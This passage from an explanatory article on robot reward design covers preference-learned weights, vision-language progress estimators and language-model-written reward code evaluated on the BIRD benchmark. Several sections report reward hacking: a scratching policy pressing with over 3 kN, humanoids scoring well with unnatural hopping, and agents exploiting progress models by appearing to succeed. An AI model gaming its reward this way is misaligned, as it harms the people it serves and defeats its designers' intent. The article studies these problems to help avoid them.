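Other teams have tried to get more from each human answer. *HALO* (2025) asks people five yes-or-no questions about the view from the robot's camera, such as whether the robot can turn left and whether it is in immediate danger. In a user study, *CRED* (2026) gave participants instructions that defined the correct reward, so the researchers could compare the learned reward with it. For navigation, the two had a median correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two other methods. Even when people are told what to prefer, a limited number of comparisons recovers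 the correct reward only roughly.

### Driving styles in Gran Turismo

Because setting weights by hand remained laborious even with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues had a computer choose them. The coefficient counts pairs, so it jumps when a pair changes order and gives the computer no hint about which way to move. They replaced it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC, which is the average over all pairs of

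y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α controls how steeply it rises.

The standard alternative, cross-entropy, penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability that Bradley–Terry gives to the person's choice. If the model ranks a pair wrongly by 5 points, cross-entropy corrects the error with a strength of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, while Soft-TAC with α = 1 corrects it with a strength of only 0.0002. Training with Soft-TAC therefore largely ignores pairs that the model cannot fit and relies on the rest.

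On Lunar Lander, landers trained from 148 human choices reached the pad in 70% of tests with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, a difference that could be due to chance. Landers trained with the standard hand-written reward reached it in 100%. In two other simulations, a hopping robot and a reaching arm, neural networks learned from thousands of pairs per person. The hopping robot's average score was 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 2,540 with the standard reward. This comparison favours the standard reward because it was also used to calculate the test score, but learned rewards clearly do not always beat a good formula.

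The designers of Gran Turismo 7, a racing game with realistic car physics, cannot look up the right reward for an aggressive or a timid driver. Researchers kept the existing reward terms and learned only the weights most relevant to each driving style.

| Style and weight | Standard reward | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: progress | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Aggressive: overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
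| Aggressive: collision penalty | 0.5 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Timid: overtaking | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Timid: collision penalty | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

With the Soft-TAC weight for speed, cars averaged 270.7 seconds a lap on a 13.6 km circuit, 5.3 seconds faster than with the standard reward. That average covers all 552 cars in the game, although the training clips came from only 19. Compared with cars trained with the standard reward, the timid cars collided and left the track less often, and finished further back. The aggressive cars collided and left the track more often, but did not make significantly more overtaking attempts or finish higher.

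The researchers labelled the clips for these three styles by lap time, or by counts of collisions, overtaking attempts and trips off the track, rather than by human preference. The experiment shows that a computer can find weights for terms that people have already written. That would help a designer who knows that closeness and delay both matter but not how to weight them, but it would not make up for leaving out what frightens people.

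### Scoring how far a task has got

There is no obvious formula for a robot's progress in folding a dress, because no distance shrinks steadily as it works. Researchers have tried to learn progress from video instead. According to *Yuheng* (2026), early systems compared the current image with a goal image or a description, but the resulting distances had no reliable scale from 0 to 1 and became less accurate when lighting or camera position changed.

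Vision-language models made a more direct approach possible. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, gave a model 30 frames from a video and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each. When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising numbers whatever the robot did. The researchers therefore shuffled all the frames except the first, so that the model had to base its estimates on what each frame showed.

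To check the answers at scale, they compared the model's ranking of the frames with their true order in time. If the model gives four successive frames 10%, 40%, 30% and 80%, two are in the wrong order and the rank correlation is 0.8. A perfect order scores 1 and a random one about 0. On 250 difficult tasks for a two-armed robot, the median correlation was 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the model first saw one solved example.

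Ma and colleagues then used the estimates to train real robots, giving more weight to the steps in human demonstrations that raised the estimated progress. Success at handing over a banana rose from 5 to 7 out of ten, but success at removing gears fell from 7 to 4.7, and at opening a drawer from 6 to 4. In the gear and drawer tasks, the overhead camera barely showed the progress, and the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.09. With ten trials per task the changes are uncertain, but they suggest that training with a poor progress estimate can give worse results than training without one.

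Time order is also an imperfect measure of progress, because a robot that drops a bottle and picks it up again has used time without getting further. For *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, researchers collected 3,156 recordings of parcel handling and bottle scanning, and marked the stages of each task and the moments when something went wrong. Their target for progress rises during normal work and falls during a mistake. If the target is at 30% and has been rising by one percentage point per frame, a mistake that lasts 20 frames lowers it to 10%.

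The researchers wrote this target by hand, deciding how much each stage is worth. A mistake lowers the target according to how long it lasts, not how serious it is. People still define what progress means, but the network learns to recognise the stages and mistakes from images, a task nobody could write as a formula.

Wang and colleagues also explain why such networks need memory. If an image could show a task that is either 20% or 80% complete, a network that averages the possibilities will output 50%, which fits neither. Their network keeps both estimates and selects the one closer to its previous estimate. It was more accurate on parcel handling than the earlier system they compared it with.

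Progress models come in many forms. Robo-Dopamine, as *ProcVLM* (2026) describes it, predicts how much progress is made between two moments, and Robometer learns from both progress scores and comparisons between whole recordings. *Dream2Reward* (2026) learns from successful demonstrations alone and rewards a step if it resembles the change that success would require.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model scored the outcome from 1 to 5, and none did well on every kind of task. Most existing recordings show successes, so the researchers made training examples of failure by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Two fairly small models trained on these examples came first and fourth. Rewards from the larger one also trained a real robot better than rewards from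 Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robots, but not as well as rewards from people.

In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that robots trained with more accurate reward models were more successful, with a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and success. A learned progress score also worked better than a learned success-or-failure score, and almost as well as the simulator's true reward.

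The main weakness is that models credit failed attempts with progress. *D&A* (2026) calls this confirmation bias and reduces it by making the model describe what success would look like before it scores the video. With that change, general-purpose models matched or surpassed models trained specifically to give rewards.

These results suggest that progress can be expressed as a reward, since a network can estimate it even for tasks with no usable measure of distance to the goal. They are less informative about crowds, because the robots were handling objects, while a robot in a corridor has to predict how long people will delay it.

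### AI models that write reward code

An AI model can also write the reward formula itself. In Eureka, a method from 2024, a language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several rewards as short programs. The system trains an agent with each reward and keeps the one whose agent performs best. The model then receives a summary of how each term behaved during training and writes new versions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a run in which a simulated arm had to press a button. The best of the first eight rewards led to success in 89% of tests, and the worst led to success in none.

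REvolve, from 2025, targets tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to measure. People watch pairs of videos and choose the better one, and the system converts their choices into ratings like those used in chess. It keeps separate groups of reward functions, combines or alters the better ones, and gives people's written criticisms to the language model.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced the BIRD benchmark in October 2026 and compared six such methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and most searches trained 40 policies. REvolve did best in three of the four groups of tasks, and no other method stood out consistently. However, the tests replaced REvolve's human raters with the benchmark's own score, so its success is not evidence that human feedback helps.

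The BIRD team also switched 30 design choices on one at a time. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most reward during training, even if a later version existed
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking rewards by whether the agent completed the task
- showing the language model its last four rounds of work

The team built two new methods by adding a few simple choices to an existing one, and these ranked first and second overall. With a budget of 16 rewards, having the model revise its rewards over several rounds worked about as well as having it write all 16 at once on seven of ten tasks.

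Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights, as human designers do. The revised rewards did not move closer to the hand-written ones supplied with the simulators, and closer rewards did not tend to perform better. Different short formulas can therefore be used to train an agent for the same task. For these tasks, the hard part was finding such a formula, and a program that can train 40 agents has an advantage in that search over a person with an hour.

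However, the search needs a way to score the trained agents. A simulator can detect whether a button has moved, but somebody has to supply the score for comfort, so the original problem of specifying comfort returns.

### The robot that scratched too hard

One of the BIRD tasks was to scratch a patient's itching arm. A trained policy earned at least 75% of the simulator's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kN of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg, which would cause severe pain.

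The simulator has a separate score for the patient's preferences, and the policy did poorly on it. The relevant knowledge could be expressed, since the simulator could measure the force, but the score that guided the search gave force too little weight or none.

Two of the researchers also watched videos of trained policies and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. These figures are weak evidence about people in general, because there were only two raters and both were authors. But people plausibly agree more readily on what a robot achieved than on how it should have moved, and a comfort reward depends on judgments about movement.

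The raters' judgements of completion matched the benchmark scores well for simple arm tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but much less closely for assistive tasks (0.36) and humanoid robots (0.26). The BIRD team suggests that force and speed are hard to judge from video, and that a vision-language model will have the same trouble.

The hand-written rewards for the humanoid tasks were also flawed, because unnatural movement could score well. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the standard reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The team then hand-programmed one robot to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned comparable rewards for walking or crawling.

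### Objections and replies

An agent that maximises a learned reward will tend to find situations in which the reward model is wrong. The model is trained on a limited set of clips, and its output is unreliable outside them. A progress model that scores failed attempts as successes is especially easy to exploit, because the robot can earn reward just by appearing to succeed. To address this, Wang, Wang and Min kept collecting comparisons while the robot learned, and recalculated the rewards of all its stored experience whenever the model changed. This catches exploits that raters can see. Hand-written rewards have the same problem, as the hopping humanoid shows, although a designer can sometimes find the loophole by arithmetic before training starts.

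Learned rewards also reflect their raters' blind spots. Robotics students who watch circles move across a screen may not notice what would startle a patient. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) collected preferences in virtual reality and on flat screens to test whether the way people watch a robot changes what they prefer. More varied raters would help. Hand-crafted reward functions are no safer in this respect, because they reflect the blind spots of the few people who wrote them.

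Members of a larger and more varied group will disagree, which creates another difficulty. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, wrong labels do not change the best reward under Soft-TAC as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. If a manoeuvre frightens 30% of people, their choices count as errors under the same reasoning. One remedy is to train a separate reward model for each person, as the researchers did for the hopping robot and the reaching arm, but a robot would then have to identify each person it passes.

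Adding more raters cannot make up for information missing from the video. The BIRD team's unsupervised method gives its AI judge measurements from the simulator as well as images. For force, a written limit may be simpler still. The standards body ISO has published limits for contact between people and robots that share a workspace, and a designer can use such a limit as a constraint without learning a reward.

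The last objection to learned rewards is that nobody can read a neural network. A designer who sees a discomfort penalty of 0.25 can at least ask whether it is too small. But people can misunderstand a formula they can read, and most of Booth and colleagues' participants misjudged a reward of four numbers that they had written themselves. Designers can also test a learned reward on pairs of trajectories, as they would a formula.

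Some learned rewards remain readable, because language models write theirs as code and Soft-TAC can learn weights for terms that people already understand. In Gran Turismo, the readable weights made the fault in the cross-entropy reward easy to spot. The researchers had trained that reward on clips that favoured speed, and it had halved the weight on progress.
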